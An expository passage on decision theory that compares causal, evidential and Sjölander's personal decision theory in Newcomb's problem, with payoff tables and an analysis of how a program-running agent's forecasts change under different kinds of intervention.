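The equation for the forecast, Y, contains the agent's decision theory and her background traits, such as age and education, but not her act, A. Intervening on the act therefore doesn't change the forecast, while intervening on the decision theory can change both.

Sjölander defines Δ as the effect on forecasts of changing everyone's decision theory. It is the share of people for whom the predictor would forecast two-boxing if everyone followed CDT, minus the share if everyone followed EDT. He assumes that people's beliefs about the population are correct, that EDT leads them to take one box, and that two theories which always prescribe the same act lead to the same forecasts. CDT then earns more than EDT if and only if Δ < x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual amounts:

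| Forecasts of two-boxing if all follow EDT | If all follow CDT | Δ | EDT average | CDT average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50% | 50.1% | 0.001 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.01 | $500,000 | $491,000 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.98 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

EDT recommends one-boxing when the proportion of two-boxers who were forecast to two-box exceeds the proportion of one-boxers who were forecast to two-box by more than x/z. This difference has the same threshold as Δ, but it is a correlation in the existing population, whereas Δ is the effect of a change. If a predictor uses only what people studied, and their subject predicts their choice very well, the difference could be 0.98 while Δ is 0. Everyone who follows EDT would then take one box, and a policy-maker who imposed EDT on the whole population would cost each person $1,000.

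Sjölander proposes personal decision theory, on which an agent should maximise her own payoff under an intervention on her act, rather than the population's average payoff. If smoking is good for 60% of people and bad for the other 40%, CDT as he defines it recommends that everyone smoke, while personal decision theory recommends that each person do what is good for her. He proves that no theory does better, provided that people's beliefs are correct and that a decision theory affects the payoff only through the act. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition whenever the predictor can detect the agent's theory, because the theory then also affects the payoff through the prediction. Personal decision theory recommends two-boxing in that problem and does no better than CDT.

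Sjölander also considers theories under which people should take both boxes with some probability p. If q(p) is the resulting share of two-boxing forecasts, the average payoff is xp + z(1 − q(p)). Two-boxing for certain is best if the slope of q is always below x/z, and one-boxing for certain is best if it is always above x/z. Otherwise, he recommends the p at which the slope equals x/z. This is right if the slope increases with p. If the slope decreases, that p gives the lowest average payoff, and either p = 0 or p = 1 is best.

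### Three forecasts under each model

We can compare the models by asking what each would leave unchanged when a machine running TwoBox considers taking one box. One predictor reads the machine's code at noon. A second knows only who made the machine, and that this maker's machines usually take both boxes. The third column concerns a distant copy of TwoBox, made by the same programmers, that plays the same game:

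| What varies | Forecast from the code | Forecast from the maker | The distant copy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act, by intervention | Same | Same | Same |
| The rule on this machine, by intervention | Changes | Same | Same |
| The rule wherever it runs, by logical intervention | Changes | Same | Changes |
| The code, along with the history that produced it | Changes | May change | Probably changes |
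| Beliefs, given the act | Change | Change, unless the agent already knows the maker | Change |

The second and fourth rows both put a different program in the machine before noon, but they differ in how it got there. An intervention installs the program without changing the maker's habits. Policy-dependent source code requires a history in which someone wrote the program, and the most likely such history may involve a different maker. The same difference appears in Demski's example of the two paths, where the right-hand path still pays $5 under an intervention on the rule but may pay a different amount in the most likely history.

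A machine that has worked out its own output cannot use the last row. It can still use the second row, but it has to ignore the fact that it contains TwoBox, and the value it calculates is what OneBox would have received.
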